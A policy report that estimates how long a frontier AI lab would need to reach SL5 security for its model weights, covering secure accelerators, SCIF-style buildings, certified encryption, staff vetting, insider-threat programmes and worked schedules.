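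Vera Rubin's security still depends on the CPU. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server*, an NVIDIA representative said the CPU's security features make it possible to protect the whole rack. NVIDIA now designs both the CPU and the accelerator, so a lab has fewer companies to trust, but the draft calls for an accelerator that is secure without relying on the CPU, and Vera Rubin's is not. It is unclear whether Vera Rubin resists sophisticated physical attacks any better than Blackwell.

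Outsiders also have trouble checking these protections. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to work out how the parts fit together before they could test them. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

### How long a secure chip takes

The best-documented example is OpenTitan, a root of trust that Google developed with several partners. Google had been buying such chips since 2009. By 2014 it had concluded that it needed its own because suppliers showed it little or nothing of their designs, according to its *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). Work on OpenTitan started from scratch in 2018. The later dates come from OpenTitan's timeline.

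| Step | Date | Months after the design freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers freeze the design | June 2023 | 0 |
| Tapeout: the finished design goes to the factory | November 2023 | 5 |
| Validated chips become available | February 2024 | 8 |
| Production begins | February 2025 | 20 |
| First products ship, in Chromebook laptops | March 2026 | 33 |

The partners spent about five years designing the chip and almost three more getting it into a product. When production began, Google expected the chip to be in Chromebooks later in 2025 and in data centres shortly afterwards. It reached Chromebooks in March 2026, and Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) said the data-centre deployment would follow later that year.

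Part of the time after the design freeze goes to testing real chips, which can reveal weaknesses that only a later version of the chip can fix. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes laboratory attacks on OpenTitan chips that led to several hardening measures, some of them for future tapeouts.

OpenTitan may be a slow example, since its partners were also inventing a way to design such chips in the open. The second generation should be quicker. Under the proposed dates in OpenTitan's roadmap, most of the new parts would start in 2026 and mature in 2027. If engineers froze that design in mid-2027 and then took another 33 months, the first products would ship in early 2030.

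A lab doesn't have to wait for OpenTitan, because NVIDIA's accelerators have had their own root of trust since the H100. OpenTitan's lead time is more relevant to devices that don't exist yet. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts to rank the most important work in AI security. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights, similar to the device RAND proposed in 2024, came eighth. If engineers started such a module from scratch in 2027 and took as long as OpenTitan's did, it would ship in about 2035. Reusing existing designs could save several years.

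NVIDIA's confidential computing took less time to go from announcement to general use. NVIDIA announced the H100 with this feature in March 2022 and gave selected customers early access in July 2023. The feature became generally available in February 2024, 23 months after the announcement, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2024). Microsoft began renting out H100 machines with confidential computing to all its cloud customers in September 2024, 30 months after the announcement.

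Even then, the feature was of little use for a frontier model. According to NVIDIA, the first general release protected only one accelerator at a time, and *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) recommended Microsoft's machines for small to medium-sized models. NVIDIA later extended support to groups of eight. The 23 months also exclude the time spent designing the chip. NVIDIA had been adding the underlying protections one generation at a time since its V100 accelerator of 2017.

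### Why a buyer has to ask early

After tapeout, a manufacturer can change a chip's software but not its circuits. NVIDIA's engineers tried to create a protected mode for Ampere, the generation before the H100, with new software alone. They could keep an attacker from reading the data, but they could not hide the program or stop the attacker from altering the program or the data. Full protection required new circuits, which NVIDIA added in the H100.

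The engineers asked for those circuits late in the H100's development, and their colleagues still included them. An outside customer probably could not count on such a late change. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that so few companies make the main AI hardware that buyers have little leverage. A lab whose parent company designs its own accelerators, as Google does, is in a better position.

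Under the draft standard, labs are to give manufacturers their requirements while a chip's basic architecture is still open, and to write the security features into the purchase contract. Several labs asking for the same features would presumably have more influence than one. Rekhi, Goren and Guo (2026), in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, report that participants at a NIST workshop similarly saw purchasing requirements as a way to make secure hardware profitable.

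The schedule is tight. If a manufacturer froze a suitable design in December 2026 and took 33 months to bring it to market, as OpenTitan did, the chip would arrive in September 2029, near the end of the task force's target period. An experienced accelerator company could well be faster. But a feature that misses one generation has to wait for the next, and the task force considers it an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

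### What an SL5 building needs

For buildings, the draft adapts ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for SCIFs. The detailed instructions are in ODNI's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020).

Under the draft, a site has red zones and black zones, and any machine with a network path to the protected models must be in a red zone. The rule covers offices too, so a researcher who works on the isolated network from a San Francisco office needs a red zone there.

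The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone form a continuous barrier that muffles conversation. The zone has no windows unless safety rules require them, and builders have to preserve the barrier wherever a pipe, duct or cable passes through. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, so that nobody can follow an employee in. Guards must be able to answer an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its material. This requirement could rule out some remote locations.

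Red zones also need protection against leaked signals, known as TEMPEST. Computers give off faint radio waves and cause small changes in the power supply, and a well-equipped spy nearby can sometimes recover data from them. Builders therefore shield the zone against radio waves, condition its power supply and remove all wireless equipment. In a Weight Enclave, the racks that process the most sensitive models also need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power.

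The task force has not yet decided whether racks need the full 100 decibels, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A lab that starts designing now has to choose the strictest option or risk expensive changes later.

### Construction and accreditation times

Official statistics on SCIFs are poor, and GAO has recommended a plan to get the accrediting agencies to report their SCIFs on time. Most published durations come from the construction and property industries.

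Adamo Security, which builds SCIFs, says that even the smallest project very rarely goes from bidding to move-in within six months. The government's review of the first set of security documents can alone take up to 90 days, according to the company's *How to cross the finish line with your SCIF or SAPF project*. Area Development, a trade magazine about choosing business sites, gives 24 to 36 months as the new estimate for accreditation. It is unclear how much of the construction that figure includes, but the two sources suggest a range from half a year for a small, simple room to three years for a difficult project.

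Accreditation overlaps with construction. The US Navy's construction command (NAVFAC, 2022) starts the process during planning and wants the approval by the day it hands over the building. A company cannot safely build first and apply afterwards, because the rules require the accrediting official to take part from the start. Adamo Security's *A look at the build-on-risk model* warns that a company without a government sponsor may end up with a SCIF it cannot use for classified work.

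The draft standard would let a lab's own chief security officer or site manager, rather than the government, approve the building. This could save months. But the task force isn't sure that private approval gives meaningful assurance, and a lab that later wanted government accreditation might have to rebuild. A lab therefore has to decide before construction whether it will ever want that accreditation.

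AI data centres without these protections can be built quickly. In 2024 xAI said it had built its first large cluster, in a disused factory in Memphis, in 122 days. Crusoe, the developer of a much larger site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, began construction in June 2024 and planned to have all eight buildings powered by mid-2026, about two years later.

A new data centre designed for SL5 might therefore take little longer than an ordinary one, if accreditation work ran alongside construction. Adding the SCIF estimate to Abilene's two years would count much of the same time twice. If the work took two to three years, a lab that already had land and power and began in December 2026 would finish between late 2028 and late 2029. This is optimistic, because a training site is far larger than most SCIFs and needs far more cooling and power, and every extra pipe and cable creates another opening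 to protect.

Many labs do not have the electricity a new site would need. According to the Institute for Progress, a new transmission line in the United States takes ten years to build on average, and the largest maker of gas turbines is reportedly sold out beyond 2030. SL5 adds little to this wait, because a lab could finish the secure design in the meantime. The power supply, rather than security, would then determine when the site opened.

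### New buildings and conversions

Converting an existing site avoids the search for land and power, which is probably why Nevo's plan for pilot facilities includes a study of conversions. Conversion may also be the quickest option for an office. A lab can build a red zone inside an ordinary building, which is similar to the small projects that take six months or more.

A working data centre is much harder to convert. The draft calls for shielding to be designed into the construction as far as practicable, and installing it around thousands of running accelerators would probably mean shutting them down. Government contractors face a milder version of this problem when they upgrade a SCIF without interrupting the work inside. Area Development suggests renting another SCIF in the meantime, but AI labs don't have that option because nobody rents out SL5 training clusters.

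The rules can also change during a long project. Many contractors had been planning SCIF upgrades around 2028. According to Cushman & Wakefield, the government withdrew its requirement for formal upgrade plans on 4 May 2026, but it still expects security to improve over time. By contrast, the Navy has made protection against radio signals mandatory in all its new SCIFs (NAVFAC, 2024).

Sites now under construction will hold much of the computing power that labs use in 2028. If their owners have not designed them for SL5, the labs will have to convert some of them or move their most valuable models elsewhere.

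### Certified equipment

The draft requires data travelling between two SL5 sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. An attacker who knows a flaw in one device still has to get past the other. Each device must be certified at Level 3 or higher under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption products.

To get a certificate, a manufacturer has an approved laboratory test the device, and a government programme then reviews the results. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months, with a wait of nearly two years before the review begins. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, the programme had certified only 19 products under the new standard by February 2024, about two years after it started accepting them.

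The wait seems to be getting shorter. Lawlor (2025), of the test laboratory Lightship Security, estimated in October 2025 that about 15 people worked on the reviews, and reported that the programme aimed to have no queue by mid-2026. It missed that goal, but the list of products in process fell from 295 in late June 2026 to 217 in August, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) and a later sec-certs count. One Intel product spent at least 341 days on the list, including 250 before anyone started the review, according to its sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

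A lab can avoid this delay by buying devices that already have certificates. It would still have to wait for something new, such as a faster device or one whose encryption can withstand quantum computers. The government has encryption devices that meet a higher standard, but only agencies and their contractors can get them. The task force has not decided whether the commercial grade is good enough for SL5.

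### Inspection and trusted suppliers

An attacker who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every protection built into it. The draft therefore tells labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, and to check critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Labs should also vet their suppliers and pass the same security requirements on to the suppliers' subcontractors.

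Inspecting a sample of chips will probably catch widespread tampering but miss a few altered chips. Suppose a lab receives 25,000 accelerators and thoroughly inspects 300. It has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip if someone has altered 1 percent of the delivery, but only about an 11 percent chance if someone has altered ten chips. Inspecting all 25,000 would take far longer, and X-rays might still not reveal a subtle change.

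The draft recommends buying from several suppliers where possible, which is hard with accelerators. It also mentions the Trusted Foundry programme, a US government scheme for chips from vetted manufacturers. Private companies can use the programme only when they are working for the government, so a lab may need a government contract before it can order through it. The draft does not estimate how long the vetting takes.

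### Engineering problems without a delivery date

A lab cannot buy some parts of SL5 because nobody has a working design for them. One is training a model across several sites. During training, accelerators exchange corrections to the weights, often every few seconds, and a full set can be about as large as the model. The draft forbids direct network connections between Weight Enclaves at different sites, and requires anything above the limit on outgoing data to travel on encrypted drives.

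RAND's SL5 benchmark allows 50 gigabytes a month out of an isolated network, though the draft itself doesn't set a limit. At that rate, one terabyte of corrections would take 20 months. A courier could deliver it in a day, which is still thousands of times slower than the exchanges in ordinary training. The draft suggests, as a speculative idea, that labs might adapt reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, to work with one delivery a day.

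A lab could avoid the problem by training at a single site, but few places can supply enough power soon. The Institute for Progress expects the largest clusters to need as much as 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear power plants. Power shortages therefore push labs to spread training over several sites, despite the security risk. The task force might relax its rule if long-distance connections proved secure enough, but it does not know whether even several encryption devices in a row would stop a top-priority state operation.

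The other large problem is serving customers, because the draft's network has no parts that the public can reach. The network is meant mainly for a lab whose models do AI research themselves, so that using a model internally is worth more than selling access to it. A lab that still depended on sales would have to offer customers a less valuable model or keep a copy of its best one under weaker protection. RAND's 2026 design for secure data centres does not solve this problem, but the tamper-proof weight module might eventually help.

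Even internal use makes it hard to stay within the limit on outgoing data. The draft suggests removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only the plan for an experiment and having a weaker model carry it out. Researchers also could not try out code interactively inside the enclave, because every program must be tested and signed before it runs there.

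Even if all code is signed, an attacker who controls the server might leak the weights by running approved operations, each harmless alone, in an unintended order. Researchers have designed an accelerator system that checks the order of operations. A lab could also combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify those without the manufacturer's help. The task force does not yet know whether either approach is practical for training or for studying a model's inner workings.

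Finally, an isolated lab still has to bring in training data, some of which may contain hidden attacks on the model. The draft requires labs to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes automatic checks, with people reviewing what the checks flag. But according to the draft, the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

A lab that trained at one site and kept its best model for internal use could avoid the first two problems. It could then reach much of SL5 with hardware and buildings it can order today or soon, but it would have to give up selling that model.

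## Lead times for vetting, security staff and organisational change

Secure chips and buildings keep outsiders away from the weights, but some of a lab's staff still need access. RAND's experts estimated that a foreign intelligence service has roughly even odds of getting an agent hired by its target in a routine operation, and a more than 80 percent chance in a top-priority one. At SL4 and SL5, hiring and vetting also limit how quickly a lab can put other measures in place. It can't open a secure site until it has vetted the people who will work there, and it can't run only reviewed code until it has enough reviewers. The lab can do much of the hiring and vetting while the site is under construction, but money speeds up only some of it.

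### How access and trust multiply

In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo argued that no head of a frontier lab has 50 employees whom they are 98 percent sure would not steal the weights. Someone might bribe those employees, blackmail them or appeal to their beliefs. But suppose that a lab does have 50 such people and gives them all full read access. If each person's behaviour is independent of the others', the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

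0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 64 percent. If the lab cuts access to ten people, that chance falls to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. To get the same result with 50 people, the lab would have to be 99.6 percent sure of each one, and no vetting process can measure trust that precisely.

A lab can reduce the risk further by requiring two people to approve every sensitive operation, so that a thief needs an accomplice. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least two people would steal is 26 percent among the 50 and under 2 percent among ten.

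Nevo's 98 percent is an illustration, and he doesn't say what period it covers. Assuming independence is also generous, because a state that wanted two accomplices could try to recruit both. The comparison still suggests starting by cutting the number of people with standing access. Anthropic did this within a few months in spring 2026, which is faster than the US government vets most people for its highest clearance.

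### How long a government clearance takes

An applicant for a US security clearance fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check the answers, and officials then decide whether to grant the clearance (adjudication). Companies normally get staff cleared for work on a classified government contract, so a lab without such a contract can't simply apply.

The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, reports government-wide times in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Figures for contractors' employees are more relevant to a lab. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives these for late 2025, and a later ClearanceJobs article has the newest ones.

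| Applicants | Period | Cases counted | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole government | January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days |
| Contractors' employees | October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
| Contractors' employees | Mid-2026 | All | 197 days | 243 days |

The government changed its method between the last two rows, so the difference between them doesn't show that contractors' waits got longer. The whole-government times were falling in early 2026 but were still about twice the official targets of 40 and 75 days.

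Older clearance figures are less reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 percent of the fiscal year 2024 timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate, and that much of the government's reporting since 2020 understated how long clearances took. Officials told GAO they had corrected the main error for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

The SL5 Task Force wants a prepared lab to be able to activate SL5 within six months. A Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes eight months on average, so a lab that relied on clearances would have to finish most of the vetting before it decided to activate SL5.

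The backlog of investigations shrank from 259,000 cases in summer 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then grew to 121,000 by mid-2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts that last figure at more than 152,000. If the AI labs together asked for 5,000 clearances, they would add only about 3 or 4 percent to the backlog, so their number of applicants is not the main obstacle.

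A lab can't pay the government to process clearances faster. In the latest Top Secret figures, adjudication took 126 of the 243 days, longer than the investigation, and only government officials can do it. Labs can reduce delays by paying for careful paperwork, since each application that investigators reject adds 12.5 days on average, and by offering high salaries to people who already have clearances. The Pentagon takes about two days to accept someone whom another part of the department has vetted, though an unresolved security question can delay the transfer.

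About 80 percent of workers in the government's system start after a preliminary check, before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The preliminary check took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions in mid-2026, although only some agencies supply this data. A lab could similarly start new employees on less sensitive work while it finished vetting them.

### Vetting by the lab itself

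The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has labs vet their own staff. It assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic company access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the government's questionnaire. Employees at SenL-3 also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, the lab interviews employees and people who know them, and employees have to give notice of travel. At SenL-5, they accept restrictions that continue after they leave the lab. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

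The draft also requires two authorised people to be present at all times in red zones, the secure areas from which staff can reach the protected models. Anyone without SenL-5 needs an escort who has it. Keeping two people at one site around the clock takes at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness, so ten custodians could barely cover one site.

The rule creates a larger staffing problem in offices, because a researcher who uses the isolated network from an office also works in a red zone. The lab must either vet most of those researchers to SenL-5 or have escorts stay with them all day. A lab could need hundreds of people vetted to the highest level, even if only a few of them could read the weights. More interviewers would speed up the vetting, but some candidates would fail it, and others might refuse such close scrutiny.

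Unlike the government, a private employer also has no right to search intelligence files, so it may not discover that a candidate's business partner works for a foreign spy agency. The draft limits labs to sources that private companies can lawfully use.

State law adds further limits. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer that orders a background report from an outside firm must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage. Lyons said these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it is about. The checks are still legal, but sharing the report may show a spy what the company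 knows. The task force is also unsure how far privacy laws in California and Illinois allow labs to monitor staff.

For these reasons, the task force leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. It calls its five vetting levels the closest a private company can get to government clearances. It lists classified contracts, information sharing with the government and new legal powers as alternatives. Nevo suggests exceptions to employment law and cites the US nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent. A lab can't get any of these just by spending more, and a change in the law has no predictable lead time.

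A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with personnel vetting among the ways agencies may work with AI companies, according to Just Security. The government could keep the sensitive information to itself and tell a lab only whether it recommends giving someone access, which would avoid part of the problem with California law. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the partnerships as for "willing" companies, so a lab would have to choose to take part.

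### Labs with international staff

Even much faster clearances would not suit the labs as they are now, because the government grants them almost exclusively to US citizens. In *Security*, Thiergart said that clearances were too slow for the AI industry and that an extremely high share of its technical staff were non-citizens, perhaps including people in critical jobs whom labs could not replace. She guessed that about 70 percent of xAI's technical staff were East Asian, but she described her numbers as informal, and this one doesn't measure how many of those employees were non-citizens.

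Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many may since have become citizens, so the figure doesn't measure how many can't get a clearance. But a lab that restricted its best models to citizens would probably lose a substantial part of its research staff.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. A lab could lose some of its security engineers just as suddenly under a similar order.

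Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, and reserving the deepest checks for the few who could move weights or disable safeguards. Export-control rules for some military technology already let companies judge employees this way, by asking about regular travel, business ties and contact with foreign officials. Even with vetting, some jobs would still need an export licence for each foreign employee, who has to stay away from the controlled work until the licence arrives. The SL5 Task Force has not yet decided what screening of non-citizens would be equivalent to the screening of citizens.

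### Hiring people who have defended against states

At SL4, a lab needs at least ten security staff with first-hand experience of state-level attacks. There is little public evidence on how long labs take to fill such jobs. Anthropic built a security team of a few dozen in about two years, but perhaps only a few of them had that experience.

The US Tech Force, which the US government launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber talent, had brought in only ten people by late May 2026 (Defense One, 2026). This is weak evidence about how fast AI labs can hire, because they can pay far more and make an offer within a week.

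Five labs that each wanted ten veterans would need only 50 people. Intelligence agencies, the military and the largest technology companies have dealt with state attackers for years, so high pay could probably attract 50 people from them within months. Former senior staff of the National Security Agency and Google already advise the SL5 Task Force. Finding several hundred people would be harder, because the labs would be competing with the government and one another for them. The June memorandum, for example, sets up a reserve of outside AI experts for national security work.

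Higher pay moves experienced people between employers faster than it increases their number. Engineers learn how a foreign intelligence service works by spending years at an organisation that such a service attacks. New hires also need time to learn a lab's systems.

### When an insider-threat programme starts to work

A lab can set up an insider-threat team quickly, but the team needs time to learn what normal behaviour looks like. The federal programmes that followed a 2011 executive order were still struggling with this after more than three years. It may be harder in AI research, because researchers often change projects and start unusual computing jobs for good reasons.

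The draft standard has the team combine information from security, legal and personnel staff, because a grievance at work may come before a theft. Software can collect computer logs within weeks, but persuading colleagues to report worrying behaviour depends on whether they trust the company to treat people fairly.

Monitoring employees also creates work for investigators. The government now checks many employees' records continuously instead of every few years. In one quarter of 2026, its queue of alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000. A lab that started monitoring before hiring enough investigators would soon have unread alerts, and any investigators it added would still need time to learn which alerts mattered.

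The first round of rescreening gives another rough lead time. If a lab finished its initial vetting in January 2027, it would not complete a full cycle until February 2028 for its weight custodians and July 2028 for everyone else. The lab would not know until then whether the process still worked once the people being vetted had become colleagues and friends of the staff running it.

### New habits for researchers

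At SL5, a researcher's daily routine depends on whether the work needs direct access to the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* places work that needs this access, including training, fine-tuning and studying a model's inner workings, in the Weight Enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers and AI models can use confined machines with few privileges to try out code that has not passed full human review.

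The change would be hardest for people who study a model by running one short program after another, each based on the last result. If each approval took a day, 20 steps that now fit into an afternoon would take four working weeks. A lab could pay for more reviewers and better testing tools to shorten the wait, but researchers would also have to change how they work by planning several experiments at once.

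At SL5, security also comes before availability. An engineer at an ordinary company may earn praise for ending an outage by bypassing a control, but at SL5 nobody may bypass one. Managers have to accept the missed deadlines and idle accelerators that result. A new policy doesn't prove that they will, and their response to the first serious outage would be better evidence.

Nobody knows how long such habits take to form in an AI lab. Microsoft took two to three years to make its secure development process compulsory, and Google's temporary exceptions lasted much longer than planned. A lab is smaller and could move faster, but its researchers are used to more freedom. In *Security*, Thiergart said that the extreme separation of information common in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also thought that very few leading engineers would agree to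 move to a remote data centre. To address this, the draft standard allows secure offices in cities.

### Know-how that people carry in their heads

A lab could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the methods it used to create them, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. Some are simple enough to explain in a half-hour call, and a lab can't confine them to a secure facility because its researchers still know them when they leave.

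These insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to train a model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who gained two years of progress at that rate could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts through a workshop and written exercises, and interviewed eight. The experts considered human spying and careless talk highly feasible routes for attackers at every level, including amateurs. The resulting framework has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Its main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that each person learns only part of it.

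| Level | How the lab divides its knowledge | Examples of what staff have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Security training and formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments have code names and access lists | Screening, behavioural monitoring and no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Travel rules, reports on relationships, compulsory holidays and remote work only from approved places |
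| ISL5 | Nobody in a top compartment works in another one | Clearance or equivalent vetting, no remote work and living quarters on site |

Many defence contractors already do roughly what ISL3 requires. A lab aiming for ISL4 needs to start early on screening, travel rules and building changes, and at ISL5 the secure facilities alone can take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that ISL5 also requires sustained work on vetting and on reorganising research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Higher pay might persuade some people to accept the restrictions, but a divided team would still be less productive than an open one.

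The experts disagreed about whether this was worthwhile, mostly because they had different views of how much a particular lab's insights are worth. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive.

The number of people with access matters even more for research methods than for weights. If 500 researchers know a method and a lab is 99.9 percent sure that each one will keep it secret, there is still about a 39 percent chance that somebody leaks it. The lab could share its next discovery with only 50 of them, but the other 450 would still know the last one. Old secrets lose value only as better methods replace them. At the historical rate of improvement, a competitor relying on a former employee's two-year-old knowledge would need eight times as much computing as the lab for the same result. Compartments that a lab sets up today may therefore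 take a couple of years to give full protection, however much the lab spends on them.

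## What money, emergency effort and AI can shorten

A lab can order chips, put up a building, vet staff and fix its software at the same time, so the whole programme takes less time than the sum of the lead times. But some steps have to wait for others. A lab can't install the chips in an unfinished building, and nobody can test a site before the equipment is in it.

### A worked schedule

One rule covers both cases:

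finish of a step = its own duration + the latest finish among the steps it depends on

This example uses a lab near SL2 that starts in January 2027 and wants an isolated SL5 site for training models and using them internally. The durations below are illustrative. The chip figure is the 33 months OpenTitan took from design freeze to first product, the site figure is the middle of a two-to-three-year range, and the others are rougher guesses.

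| Step | Depends on | Duration in months | Finishes in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory: find every copy of the weights and cut access | – | 6 | 6 |
| SL3 work: finish the software and procedures | Inventory | 12 | 18 |
| SL4 store: put an isolated weight store into use | SL3 work | 18 | 36 |
| Requirements: decide what the chips and site must do | – | 6 | 6 |
| Chips: get secure accelerators | Requirements | 33 | 39 |
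| Site: construct and approve the building | Requirements | 30 | 36 |
| Staff: hire and vet | Requirements | 12 | 18 |
| Installation | All of the above | 6 | 45 |
| Outside testing and repairs | Installation | 6 | 51 |

Installation can't start until the chips arrive in month 39. It takes six months, so it ends in month 45, and testing ends in month 51, at the end of March 2031.

The critical path runs through requirements, chips, installation and testing. If the lab takes a month longer to settle its requirements, the whole programme ends a month later, but vetting could finish 21 months late without changing the end date.

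Shortening the critical path helps only until another path becomes the longest. If the chips took 24 months instead of 33, the programme would end only three months earlier, because installation would then wait for the site and the SL4 store.

The example optimistically assumes that the lab already has land and electricity, that a manufacturer is ready to freeze a suitable design as soon as it receives the requirements, and that the testers find nothing that requires a new chip. A flaw in the chip's circuits could add years.

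### Three plans

RAND generally recommends that a lab get one level working well before it spends heavily on the next, because the cost and effort rise steeply. In the example, a lab that followed this advice would complete SL3 in month 18 and SL4 in month 36. It would start writing its requirements for SL5 only then, and would complete that level 51 months later, in month 87, more than seven years after it began.

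RAND advises labs that need several levels within a few years to start the slow items of the higher levels immediately. The schedule in the table follows this advice, which saves three years. However, the lab has to commit money before it knows exactly what it needs, for instance how much shielding each rack should have.

The third plan is much smaller. The lab prepares one shielded room, fills it with the best accelerators already on sale, and moves in one finished model that only its own staff will use. This would take 24 months, assuming three months to settle the requirements, 12 to prepare the room and vet about 20 people, three to install the equipment and six to test it.

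| Plan | Months | End date | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level after another | 87 | March 2034 | Training and internal use |
| Slow items started at once | 51 | March 2031 | Training and internal use |
| One small enclave | 24 | December 2028 | One finished model, used internally |

The enclave would probably fall short of SL5 because the accelerators now on sale have security gaps, though the guards and the shielded room would make up for some of them. The lab would also have trained the model somewhere less secure, and moving it into the enclave would not help if someone had already stolen a copy.

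Still, the enclave is the only one of the three plans that provides any protection against the most capable attackers before 2030. *After Mythos*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes something similar, a small pilot in which US agencies and industry would test whether advanced security measures are feasible for running models, and what they cost. A lab could also use an enclave to practise for the larger site during its construction.

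### Why parallel work still finishes late

A lab that does its security work in parallel finishes only when the slowest stream does. The more streams there are, the more likely at least one will be late, and a schedule with only a single estimate of how long each stream will take doesn't show this risk.

Five is a realistic number. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, divides the work for SL5 into hardware, software, people, facilities and integrated security operations. Suppose that each stream has a 70 percent chance of finishing within three years and that delays in one have nothing to do with delays in another. The chance that all five finish in three years is then

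0.7^5 ≈ 0.17

So five managers could each truthfully report that they will probably finish on time, while the programme has about a one in six chance of doing so. For the programme to have even odds, each manager's work stream would need about an 87 percent chance of finishing on time.

A little more time makes it much more likely that all five streams will finish. If each has a 90 percent chance of finishing within four years, the chance that all five do is 59 percent.

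Real delays are not independent. If a chief executive loses interest, every stream slows down at once. The true chance would therefore probably lie between 17 and 70 percent, reaching 70 percent only if the same causes decided the outcome of all five streams.

### What shortens each step

| What shortens the step | Steps |
|---|---|
| Money | Hiring experienced security staff; reviewing code; buying equipment that already exists; inspecting more of the chips in a delivery |
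| Executive priority | Cutting access to the weights; changing network rules; moving engineers from products to security; accepting outages |
| Government authority | Deciding on clearances; checking staff and suppliers against intelligence files; testing with a state's own methods; changing employment law |
| Only elapsed time | Designing and making chips; certifying new equipment; much of vetting; testing under sustained attack |

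An emergency effort works best on the steps that need an executive decision. Anthropic showed this in spring 2026, when most of its teams met strict security criteria within about three months. Even if a similar effort cut the inventory and SL3 work in the example from 18 months to nine, the lab would still finish in month 51, because neither step is on the critical path. But it would be better protected against criminals and insiders nine months sooner, which may be reason enough to make the effort.

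A lab can also pay two manufacturers to develop the same chip feature, even though it can't pay a factory to make the chip in half the time. If each manufacturer independently has a 70 percent chance of delivering within three years, the chance that at least one does is 91 percent. A lab with an independent backup for each of the five streams would raise its chance of finishing in three years from 17 to 62 percent. This would be extremely expensive, and for some streams it may not be possible.

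Several steps that need government authority can start before there is a national programme. Nevo wants such a programme, but IFP adds that each action he recommends would be useful without it. IAPS proposes that the National Security Agency extend its industry partnerships to AI developers and their data centres, so it could look for signs of state attacks on companies that volunteer.

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national deterrence strategy first in importance and partnerships between government and industry sixth. Deterrence would not shorten any of the steps, but if it worked, a lab would face fewer serious attacks while completing them. Gekker and colleagues also warn that companies may adopt even existing fixes late or never because of their cost, the difficulty of fitting them into company systems or a lack of staff to do the work.

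Money shortens testing under attack less than one might expect. An attacker in RAND's OC4 category has a year for one operation. A team testing for six months can look for the same weaknesses, but it can't imitate an intruder who waits ten months for somebody to make a mistake. RAND describes OC5 operations as lasting several years, so a realistic rehearsal of one would take longer than most of the construction.

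### Whether a prepared lab could activate SL5 in six months

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the SL5 Task Force's six-month aim as three to six months. Installation and testing alone take a year in the worked schedule, so to meet that aim a lab would have to do most of both before deciding to activate.

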